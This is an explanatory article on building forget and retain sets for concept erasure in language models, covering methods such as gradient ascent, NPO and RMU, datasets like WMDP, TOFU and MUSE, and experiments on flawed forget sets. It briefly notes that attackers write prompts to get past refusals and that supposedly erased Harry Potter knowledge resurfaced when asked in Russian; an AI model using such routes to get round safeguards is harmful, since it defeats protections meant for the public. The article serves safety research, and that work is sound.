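# Building the datasets for concept erasure: hand-made forget and retain sets, and how far their construction can be automated

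## What concept erasure is, and what the forget and retain sets do

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge, but keeps the rest of what it learned. Most of the work concerns large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). An erasure method needs a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose. Most methods also take a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. People have mostly built both sets by hand, one concept at a time, and this labour limits how many concepts they can erase.

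"Concept erasure" can also mean a different operation, which removes a labelled attribute, such as gender, from a model's internal representations. *LEACE* (2023) and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) study this operation, which uses labels instead of forget text.

### Why remove knowledge, and why not retrain

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worry in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an AI assistant for biology could help someone overcome obstacles to building a weapon. Developers usually guard against this by training models to refuse, but attackers write prompts that get round the refusal. These prompts can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have.

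Privacy is another motive for concept erasure. The chatbot Iruda drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, as Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) recount in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". How that right applies to language models is still unsettled, according to *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, a survey by Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024). Copyright holders have a related complaint, since models can reproduce passages from the books they were trained on.

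Deleting the unwanted documents and retraining the model from scratch gives what Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call exact forgetting, meaning that the model is no different from one that never saw the data. But every request would require a full training run. Retraining also requires access to the training data, which a company that builds its service on someone else's model, such as Meta's Llama 2, does not have, even where the law obliges it to act. Someone would also have to find the documents first, and information about one subject may be scattered across many of them.

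Erasure methods adjust an already trained model. Researchers use retraining without the unwanted data mainly as a comparison in small experiments. TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, is small enough for them to train a comparison model on data that leaves out the authors to be forgotten.

### The objective

Most of these methods fit one formula. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it as

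$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. Each item pairs a prompt x with its response y or, for running text, the passage so far x with what comes next y. 𝔼 means an average over the set. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse at a forget item, and the retain loss ℓ_r rises as the model gets worse at a retain item or drifts from its old behaviour on it. The weight λ, zero or more, sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Training changes θ in small steps to reduce the sum. Changing θ too little causes under-forgetting, where the knowledge can still be extracted, and changing it too much causes over-forgetting, where other knowledge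 is lost too.

The concept itself appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose someone wants a model to lose one historical event, the sinking of the Swedish warship *Vasa*. All the optimiser has to work with is a pile of sentences:

| Forget set | Retain set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| The *Vasa* sank in Stockholm harbour on 10 August 1628, on its maiden voyage. | The English warship *Mary Rose* sank in the Solent in 1545. | Which ship went down in front of a Stockholm crowd in 1628? (The model should fail.) |
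| The *Vasa* carried heavy guns on two decks and was too top-heavy to survive a gust of wind. | Stockholm lies where Lake Mälaren meets the Baltic Sea. | In which decade did salvagers raise the *Vasa*? (The model should fail.) |
| King Gustavus Adolphus, who had ordered the *Vasa*, was at war in Prussia when it sank. | Gustavus Adolphus died at the Battle of Lützen in 1632. | Which Swedish king took his country into the Thirty Years' War? (The model should answer.) |

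Real sets are far larger. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) used 5,000 forget texts of up to 700 characters each to erase biosecurity knowledge.

### What the main methods do with the two sets

**Gradient ascent** is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error on a text. Jang and colleagues instead raised the error on the forget items, and they used no retain set. General ability held up well in their larger models when they erased a few sequences at a time, but dropped substantially when they erased many at once. Prediction error has no upper limit, so training keeps raising it even on a sentence the model has already forgotten. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) called the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model ends up writing gibberish.

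Gradient difference adds a retain loss to gradient ascent, so comparing the two methods isolates what the retain set contributes. Fan and colleagues used both to erase 5% of the authors in TOFU from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model's general usefulness score fell from 0.62 to 0.00 with gradient ascent alone, but only to 0.56 with the retain loss. The retain loss did not improve the forgetting, and neither method came close to the retrained model on the forgotten authors.

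**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** treats each forget item as an answer that a person has rejected. Its forget loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting that controls how sharply the pressure eases. As the ratio falls towards zero, so does the loss, and the item stops pulling on the parameters. As β shrinks to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues paired it with ordinary prediction loss on the retain set.

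**SimNPO** drops NPO's comparison with the original model and uses only the model's current probability for the response, adjusted for the response's length. Fan and colleagues developed it after noticing that NPO does too little to unlearn strongly memorised items, which need the most unlearning. On the same TOFU task, the forget score, which measures how hard it is to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one, rose from 0.79 to 0.99, while usefulness stayed about the same.

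**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute from the text. It pushes the activations for forget items at one layer towards a fixed random vector, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes it, and penalises any change in the activations for retain items. The method comes from the WMDP paper. One version of that paper calls it CUT and pushes the activations for forget items in the direction that runs from the activations for "You are an expert at" some topic to those for "You are a novice at" it.

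**Representation rerouting** also acts on activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues designed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) to interrupt harmful answers, and later researchers used it for erasure. It trains the model to make its activations on forget items orthogonal to the original ones, while keeping its activations on retain items close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on forgetting and ends with equal weight on forgetting and retaining. The forget items have to trigger the activations that the method is meant to change. A model with refusal training might have refused if the harmful request were included, so for these models Zou and colleagues removed the request from each forget item and kept only the answer.

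**Erasure of Language Memory (ELM)** trains the model to predict forget texts as a novice would. Gandikota and colleagues run the original model on each forget text twice, once with a prefix that presents the writer as an expert on the concept and once with a prefix that presents the writer as a novice. They then train the model to favour the words that the novice prefix makes more likely. On retain texts, they train it to match its original predictions. In the small open model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 64.4% to 29.7% (guessing scores 25%), while the score on a broad academic test fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. Unlike the general formula, ELM needs a name for the concept to put in the prefixes.

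**UNDIAL** (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does not use a retain set. It takes the original model's raw score for each token of the forget text, subtracts a fixed amount, and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions. Because these targets stay fixed, training converges instead of diverging. In a test that required forgetting some BBC News articles and retaining others, UNDIAL balanced forgetting and usefulness better than rival methods that did train on retain data. A retain set is therefore not strictly necessary. Part of its purpose is to counteract an unstable forget loss, which matters less when the loss is stable. But without a retain set, UNDIAL has no place for the sentence about Lützen, or any other instruction about where the erasure should stop.

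### The concept, the forget set and the evaluation set

People who say they have "erased the *Vasa*" may mean the concept, the forget set or the evaluation set. The concept is what the requester has in mind, and it has no clear boundary. It includes the crew, the inquest, the salvage and the museum, in any wording and any language. The forget set is a finite stand-in for the concept. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* that it "approximates" the domain to be removed. The evaluation set is a separate sample of questions used to test whether the erasure worked.

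*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap between a concept and its forget set precise by defining two sets. The real forget set contains the passages on the subject that occur in the training data. The ideal forget set adds every other text that carries the same information, including paraphrases and logical consequences. Nobody can write out the whole ideal set, so a curator can only try to cover it well and hope that the erasure method generalises from the examples it gets.

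The *Vasa* example includes such a gap on purpose, since none of its forget items mentions that salvagers raised the ship in 1961. If the erased model still answers a question about the salvage, the method may have failed to generalise, or the curator may be at fault for leaving the salvage out. The forget loss can't be used to tell which, because it could reach its minimum in either case. Including a fact in the forget set can also cause problems. One forget item names Gustavus Adolphus, and training the model to forget that sentence may damage what it has learned about him in general. The sentence about his death at Lützen is meant to protect that knowledge, and the question about the Thirty Years' War tests whether it did.

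That check is meaningful only if the questions stay out of training. Li and colleagues kept the questions of WMDP, their test of hazardous knowledge, away from the erasure method because they wanted it to remove a whole field of knowledge from limited samples. If the test had repeated the forget items, a model could have passed by losing particular sentences while keeping the facts. Xu and colleagues note that models that have unlearned TOFU's fixed question-and-answer pairs can indeed still answer paraphrases of them. An evaluation set is also a finite sample, though, and three questions about the *Vasa* would leave much of a model's knowledge of the ship untested.

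The meaning of "retain set" also varies. Zhang and colleagues give the textbook definition, which is all the training data outside the forget set. In most experiments on language models, the retain set is instead a modest sample of general text. Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of what a model has learned is then in neither set, and whether the model keeps it depends on how far the forgetting spreads, which in the WMDP experiments was as far as introductory virology.

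### From a whole field to a single page

Requests for erasure also differ in size, and the size decides how well a finite list of examples can stand for the target.

A **domain** such as biosecurity is the hardest to define. Xu and colleagues describe domains as non-enumerable, meaning that no list of statements covers one completely, and the boundary with ordinary biology is unclear. An **entity**, such as one person or the *Vasa*, has a clearer boundary, but the facts about it may be spread over many documents, and they involve other people, places and events that should not be erased.

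A **single fact**, such as the ship's sinking in 1628, is smaller still. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) targets individual scientific claims. A curator can write the statement and a batch of paraphrases, which should cover most of the ideal set. The neighbouring facts are harder to handle, since a model that keeps enough of them may be able to work out the missing one.

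A forget set for the **verbatim text** of a work can be complete, because the target is a particular string of words. Jang and colleagues erased 200-token passages and used an exact threshold for forgetting. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduces unseen text on average. A model could pass that test on a page about the *Vasa* and still give the date the ship sank.

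The reason for a request does not always settle which level applies, though it should. A personal detail can harm privacy in any wording, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out, whereas copyright protects the form of a text and not the facts in it. On that reading, a model that can discuss a novel without reciting it does not necessarily infringe copyright. Yet Zhu and colleagues, who used the Harry Potter novels as their case of copyrighted content, tested the erasure with multiple-choice questions about the books. Those questions test whether the fictional world has been erased, which is a much larger target than the text the law protects and requires a different forget set.

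## How existing datasets were built by hand, and what they cost

Li and colleagues put the cost of WMDP at more than $200,000, or about $55 for each of its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. These questions are an evaluation set. The same project, which has 57 listed authors, also produced the forget sets, but Li and colleagues describe those in much less detail.

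### WMDP, from threat model to forget set

The team began with threat models, which set out how an attacker would build a weapon and where an AI model could help. In the biosecurity model, the attacker plans an attack, repeatedly designs, builds and tests an agent, and then releases it. The team asked outside experts which areas of biology to cover, and concentrated on agents that can spread through a population because it expected most new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology. The cybersecurity model has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised computer. The chemistry model runs from procuring materials to deploying the weapon.

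The team then divided each field into subfields, six of them in biosecurity, and decided how much weight to give each. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions concern finding weaknesses in code and network traffic and building tools to exploit them, and only 20 concern reconnaissance. Li and colleagues chose this weighting because they considered building an exploit the hardest part of many attacks, and one where language models could help a great deal.

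Li and colleagues kept the most dangerous facts out of the WMDP questions because a public list of them would help attackers. They sorted knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge closely related to weapons, and knowledge of the weapons themselves. They wrote questions only about the middle level, on the theory that a model that doesn't know the precursors and components can't work out how to make the weapon. They also left out most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because erasing it could hurt legitimate users. WMDP is therefore a deliberate proxy for the most dangerous knowledge, and people had to decide where the middle level starts and ends.

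Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. In biosecurity and chemistry, two additional experts checked every question for sensitivity, which meant 3,362 readings for the 1,681 questions that were kept. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the whole set against US export controls.

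For the biosecurity forget set, the team collected papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, that had served as sources for the questions. For the matching retain set, it sampled general biology papers and used keywords to exclude the questions' topics. An appendix describes the selection of both sets in two sentences. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the *WMDP Benchmark* page lists the forget set separately from the questions, with about 24,500 rows, apparently one per paper. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) split the same corpus into 598,933 passages of about 188 words each, or more than 100 million words in total. There are about 19 papers for every question, so the question writers probably did not study each one closely.

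Using the same papers for the questions and the forget corpus also weakens the test. The erasure method uses the papers behind the questions, though not the questions themselves, so a low score on WMDP's biosecurity questions is poor evidence that it also removed knowledge of hazardous biology that the corpus leaves out.

To build the cybersecurity forget set, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for about 20 hand-picked phrases, such as "firmware extraction" and "network tunneling". A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, then followed human-written instructions to rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed offensive procedure it contained, and the team kept passages that scored 9 or higher. Zhu and colleagues later used this partly machine-curated set as their "expert-curated" standard for comparison with machine-made ones.

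Li and colleagues chose not to erase chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to erase it using a forget set that outsiders can't inspect.

Xiaoyuan Zhu, who had worked on WMDP, led the 2025 attempt to replace this kind of curation. Zhu and colleagues complain less about the hours it takes than about how unclear it is which sources to use and what to consider in a new domain. Someone who wanted to erase another hazardous field could reuse WMDP's software, but would need a new threat model, new experts and new sources.

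### Novels, invented authors, news and hacking write-ups

Other teams spent far less expert time, usually because they chose a target that came with its own text.

The forget set in *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) consists of the text of the novels and a substitute target for each word. Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama 2 to continue a passage as if it had never been trained on the books. They gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with a neutral replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They substituted these replacements into the text, recorded which words Llama 2 predicted, and adjusted the predictions using a second copy of the model trained further on the books. Then they trained the original model to make the adjusted predictions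 on the unaltered text.

The training took about one GPU-hour, and much of the remaining work was checking. GPT-4 wrote 300 test prompts from passages in the books, following examples that Eldan and Russinovich had picked by hand. It also graded the answers at first, but so inaccurately that people had to inspect the final model's answers. They found a few leaks, such as the model still naming Hogwarts when asked for a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich suspect the cause was that their forget set covered the books but not the merchandise, the theme park and the rest of the Harry Potter world.

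In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made up the knowledge they wanted to erase. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They therefore had a complete record of the model's training data about each author, which no one has for a real subject.

GPT-4's fictional authors also needed human supervision. In a first draft of 50 authors, most had birth years between 1970 and 1980, with a very high concentration in 1975, and most of the book titles used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues worried that such patterns would carry knowledge from GPT-4's training into a dataset that was supposed to be new. They therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and drew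 title words from a dataset of real books. They then checked by hand that the authors had become more varied.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. For news, it randomly splits BBC articles from after August 2023 into those to forget, those to retain and those to keep out of training. A random split takes almost no labour, but the articles to forget have no subject in common, so the news set tests the removal of documents and not of a concept. For books, *MUSE* puts the Harry Potter novels in the forget set and pages from a fan wiki in the retain set. Eldan and Russinovich had put similar text, synthetic wiki-style entries about the same books, in their forget set.

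The CTFTime set took the least judgement to build. CTFTime is a website that hosts write-ups from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Tamirisa and colleagues scraped the write-ups numbered 1 to 39,181 and kept those longer than 150 characters. After download errors, slightly over 18,000 remained. Nobody sorted them by content, yet Zhu and colleagues counted this set as expert-curated too. In four of their six comparisons, the model lost more general ability with this set than with WMDP's cybersecurity set. Tamirisa and colleagues also wanted a second, unseen forget set for each field to test their defence against. They had one for biology but couldn't obtain any of equal quality for chemistry or cybersecurity.

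| Dataset | Forget set | Retain set | Who wrote the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | About 24,500 PubMed papers | WikiText | Experts |
| Harry Potter (2023) | 2.1 million tokens of the novels and 1 million of synthetic text about them | None | GPT-4, from hand-picked examples |
| TOFU | 40, 200 or 400 question-and-answer pairs | The rest of the 4,000 pairs | GPT-4 |
| MUSE, news | 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles | 1.6 million tokens of other BBC articles | GPT-4 |
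| MUSE, books | The Harry Potter novels (1.1 or 3.3 million tokens; the paper gives both figures) | 0.5 million tokens of a fan wiki | GPT-4 |
| CTFTime | About 18,000 write-ups | Biology passages and general instruction data | Experts, for WMDP |

Researchers still rely on several of these sets, which date from 2023 and 2024. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and WikiText as the retain set, the same pairing that Li and colleagues chose more than two years earlier. *ICCU* (2026) uses both WMDP and TOFU, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for the field. Harry Potter also remains a standard target, although researchers no longer need the novels to build a forget set for it.

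### The labour that remains in 2026

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball, uranium and the Second World War. For each concept, they scraped the corresponding Wikipedia pages and sampled 300 sentences as the forget set. Another 300 sentences from English Wikipedia were the retain set. Wikipedia's editors had already grouped the material by topic, so no expert had to choose the documents.

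The evaluation set took more work. Each concept has 200 questions, 100 about the concept and 100 about similar subjects that the model should still know, such as other fantasy novels in the case of Harry Potter. That makes 3,600 questions, nearly as many as WMDP has. Open-ended questions for 11 concepts already existed from earlier research, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote them for the other seven. It also wrote three wrong options for every question to create multiple-choice versions. People then reviewed samples for factual accuracy. Suslik and colleagues used half of the questions to tune the erasure methods and half to test them.

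Experts wrote and checked every WMDP question, but nobody wrote or even read every item here. People still chose the concepts, decided which subjects count as similar, wrote the prompts and spot-checked the output. This is light work by comparison, but it still takes much longer than the erasure. The method Suslik and colleagues introduce needs 7 to 18 seconds per concept to find what to change in the model and about one second to change it.

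A lighter process also changes what people can ask to have erased, because it works for subjects with a good Wikipedia page. Most people who might ask a company to remove their personal details don't have one.

### Biases in the choice of material

Papers often reuse the same few famous subjects. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), Lee et al. (2024), Zhu et al. (2025) and Suslik et al. (2026) all erased Harry Potter. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but a method could become good at erasing Harry Potter without being good at erasing much else. This is only a suspicion, and it is unclear whether Harry Potter is easier or harder to erase than other subjects. Eldan and Russinovich thought that the books' many distinctive names had probably made erasure easier, but that the amount of Harry Potter text in the training data had made it harder. They were unsure whether their method would work on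 non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms to replace and more abstract ideas.

Popular subjects also crowd out obscure ones. Maini and colleagues doubted that it makes sense for a model to forget a former US president. They expected real requests to come from private people who appear in only a few documents, and they were optimistic that a model could forget such people without much damage. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) gives a reason to be less optimistic. It compares two forget sets of equal size, one of randomly chosen records and one of the records with the rarest personal data, and measures the privacy risk that remains after unlearning. The usual random choice makes unlearning look safer than it is for people in the minority. MUSE's news set, which Lee and colleagues split at random, would not reveal this effect.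 Researchers have measured it for personal records, but it is still a guess for concepts such as an obscure historical event.

The effect of working in English has had the most attention. In 2024, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* showed that a model which had seemingly forgotten the Harry Potter books readily gave facts about them when asked in Russian. In January 2026, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* still described the problem as largely unexplored, and noted that forgetting in English usually carries over to other languages only to a limited extent. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) likewise found that most forgetting stayed within the language of the forget set, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

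In later experiments, forgetting spread unevenly between languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that it spreads more easily between languages that share a script or a family, and that the spread also depends on how much of each language the model saw in training. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports similar asymmetries in three model families. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), by contrast, gradient ascent on an English forget set removed nearly all of the target knowledge in every language tested, while an Arabic forget set left more of it behind. With another method, the model still scored 0.519 on the target knowledge in English after forgetting it in Bengali, but only 0.009 in Bengali after forgetting it in English.

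Part of the apparent success of English comes from damage to the models. With gradient ascent, they lost knowledge they were supposed to keep along with the target. The damage can also extend to other languages. In one test with an Arabic forget set, the score for retained knowledge was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages. A team that tests only in the language of its forget set would miss this. The effect of language is well established, but its size depends on the method and the pair of languages. An English-only dataset can cause both under-forgetting and over-forgetting.

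Fixed templates are another weakness. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question and to make every answer detailed and self-contained. A model trained on such pairs could learn to fail on questions in that format while retaining the facts, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' observation that models can still answer paraphrased questions. The format of the test also matters. After Suslik and colleagues used RMU to erase concepts from Gemma 2, a small Google model, it correctly answered 7.3% of open-ended questions about those concepts but 43.4% of multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Open-ended questions alone would have made the erasure look nearly complete.

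TOFU's invented facts may also be easier or harder to remove than real knowledge, because a model learns them in a short burst of extra training, from 20 tidy pairs per author, whereas it picks up real knowledge from many documents over the whole of its training. Li and colleagues contrast WMDP's real-world information with "artificially chosen deletion sets", and Lee and colleagues present MUSE's larger, real texts as an advance on TOFU, but neither comparison isolates the effect of using invented facts. Eldan and Russinovich came closer in a side experiment. They tested their erasure method on Llama 2, which already knew Harry Potter, and on Phi-1.5, a smaller model trained only on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. The results were very similar. This is mild evidence that deliberately added knowledge responds to erasure like knowledge a model already had, but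 it comes from a single method, and the added material was real novels rather than made-up facts.

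## Controlled experiments on incomplete, over-broad and noisy forget sets

A real forget set usually has several flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a bad erasure. Some researchers have therefore introduced a single known flaw into a forget set and measured what changed. Their results look contradictory. In one experiment, a model largely kept the facts about a person that the forget set left out. In another, leaving out 95% of a forget set on biosecurity made almost no difference.

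### Facts left out and facts never learned

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a person who finds that a chatbot reveals some of their personal details and asks for those details to be removed. The person can list their details but can't see which ones the model has learned, so the list may omit details the model has learned and include ones it hasn't. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch forget-set misalignment.

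To produce both errors deliberately, they used TOFU's invented authors, about whom a model can learn only from the experiment's training data. They picked 20 authors and split 15 question-and-answer pairs about each into three groups of five. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two of the groups and on all the pairs about the other 180 authors, leaving out the third group. They then ran gradient ascent with no retain loss, once on each of two forget sets. The first set held the 100 pairs from one of the trained groups, and the second added the 100 pairs left out of training.

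| Average probability of the correct answer | Before erasure | After 60 steps, incomplete forget set | After 60 steps, with never-learned items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but omitted from the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retain set (the other authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the incomplete forget set, the score on the omitted facts fell to 0.624, only slightly further than the score on facts about unrelated authors. Forgetting five facts about a person had almost no specific effect on the other five, which declined only because the whole model was getting worse. After 24 steps, the requested facts already scored 0.650, while the omitted facts scored 0.901 and the retain set 0.888.

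Adding never-learned items lowered the retain set to 0.412. The retain set was lower even when the two runs had forgotten about the same amount, so further forgetting does not fully explain the drop. After 48 steps, the requested facts were at 0.327 in the run without these items and 0.350 in the run with them, while the retain set was at 0.669 and 0.435, respectively.

### The gradient analysis

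Kim and colleagues explain both results with a short calculation. Write L_D for the average loss (prediction error) on a set of examples D, and g_D for its gradient, which lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter of the model increases. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set F, with learning rate η, changes the parameters from θ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

For a small step, the change in the loss on D is roughly the change in each parameter times the slope of the loss in that parameter, added up over all parameters. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

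$$L_D(\theta') \approx L_D(\theta) + \langle \theta'-\theta,\; g_D\rangle$$

Since θ′ − θ equals η g_F, the change in loss is

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and sums the results. Forgetting F also damages D if the inner product is positive, and leaves D unaffected to first order if it is zero.

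Now suppose that F contains n_K items the model knows and n_U items it never learned, n in total. The loss on F is an average, so its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the two groups. For the retain set R this gives

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\,\frac{n_K}{n}\langle g_K, g_R\rangle \;+\; \eta\,\frac{n_U}{n}\langle g_U, g_R\rangle$$

The first term is the damage from erasing real knowledge, and the second is the damage from trying to erase knowledge that isn't there.

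An invented example with three parameters shows how this works. The first parameter stores the requested facts, the second stores the omitted facts, and the third supports a general ability to answer questions. The gradients are (4, 0, 1) for the requested known facts, (0, 4, 2) for the omitted facts, (0, 0, 2) for the retain set and (0, 0, 6) for the never-learned items, and η is 0.01.

If the forget set contains only requested facts that the model knows, one step raises the loss on them by 0.01 × (16 + 1) = 0.17. It raises the loss on both the omitted facts and the retain set by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If never-learned items make up half of the forget set, the loss on the retain set rises by 0.01 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 12) = 0.07, with 0.06 coming from those items. Forgetting also slows, because the loss on the requested facts rises by only 0.01 × (½ × 17 + ½ × 6) = 0.115. If only one item in ten were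 never learned, the retain loss would rise by 0.03.

In the real model, Kim and colleagues recomputed the inner products at every training step. To see whether forgetting spread to the omitted facts, they subtracted the rise in the retain loss from the rise in the loss on those facts. The difference stayed near zero. The inner product with the retain set was far larger for never-learned items than for known ones. Their explanation is that a never-learned item has no stored fact for the update to change, so its gradient alters abilities the model uses for everything.

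*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same inner product to compare erasure methods, and its analysis suggests why unfamiliar items have such a strong effect. Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of a token's probability p, and the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. A token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a weight of 100, and one with probability 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.1. The net difference is smaller because the gradient of p is also smaller for the less likely token. With respect to the model's raw score for the token, the gradient of log p is 1 − p, which is 0.99 for the first token and 0.1 for the second. The paper was concerned with tokens whose probability training had already lowered, but the same arithmetic applies to an answer the model never knew.

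The approximation holds only while the model stays close to where it started, so after 60 steps it can explain the direction of an effect better than its size. The measured scores are better evidence of the size, and they are less uniform than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues also scored how much of the correct answer the model wrote, which on the retain set was 0.640 after the first run and 0.609 after the second. The never-learned items made the model much less confident in its correct answers, but it still wrote almost as much of them.

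Gradient ascent is also prone to the collapse that Zhang and colleagues described, whatever the forget set contains. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found that correlation between the forget and retain data can be enough to make it fail. In their logistic regression example, it could leave the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning, and this can happen even when the forget set is correct.

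A second test by Kim and colleagues used larger forget sets, with mixed results. They compared three sets written by language models, one of them produced by CONFS, their method for extracting the target model's knowledge. Never-learned facts made up 91%, 68% and 54% of the sets, and the retain loss rose from 0.45 by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively, which is the predicted order. But in the paper's main results, gradient ascent left the retain set's answer probability at 0.527, 0.368 and 0.621 for the same three kinds of set. It was lowest, at 0.331, for the exact forget set, which contained only facts the model had learned. The model forgot different amounts in each run, so these figures are not a clean comparison. With a retain loss added, the probabilities were 0.759, 0.768 and 0.781 for the three kinds of set and 0.843 for the exact set. These followed the predicted order, but the differences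 were small. Never-learned items do harm, but a retain loss seems to prevent much of it.

### Masked, rewritten and watermarked text

In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the text of the forget set but kept its subject matter. They worked mainly with WMDP's biosecurity papers and the model Zephyr-7B. In one version, they masked random tokens in every passage to imitate a curator who has only fragments of a document. In another, they had the target model paraphrase each passage without adding or changing information. In the remaining versions, a model paraphrased the text while adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise its model's output. A forget set written by a commercial model might well contain such a watermark.

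The experiments used two watermarking schemes. KGW splits the vocabulary into two lists at every step and favours one, while SynthID picks each token through a knockout tournament among candidates. MMLU is a broad academic test. The results below are for RMU as the erasure method.

| Forget set | WMDP accuracy (lower means more forgotten) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9% | 58.1% |
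| Clean text | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Mild KGW watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Medium SynthID watermark | 32.2% | 56.8% |

The models also tended to fail on the same questions. The errors after training on each damaged set overlapped by more than 93% with the errors after training on clean text.

Forgetting weakened noticeably, however, once more than about 30% of the tokens were masked. The strongest KGW watermark made the text clumsy and repetitive, and the model's accuracy after erasure was 37.6% instead of 32.3%. A second experiment used NPO to erase the Harry Potter novels. The model forgot the books with every version of the text, but its score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with the clean text and to 50.7 with the rewritten text.

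To explain the tolerance, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to mark the tokens in each passage that mattered most for biosecurity. Rewriting preserved 94.5% of them, since a paraphrase still names the pathogen and the technique. Erasing with those tokens alone worked about as well as erasing with the full text. But the rewriting prompt didn't allow new information, so the experiment doesn't test generators that make up facts, which is how items the model never learned would get into a synthetic forget set.

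### When a small subset does the work of the whole

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, point out that the original RMU experiments used only the first 600 of about 25,000 articles in WMDP's forget corpus. They tested how far a forget set can shrink before erasure suffers. Their simplest way of choosing a coreset, a small subset that can replace the full set, was to draw it at random.

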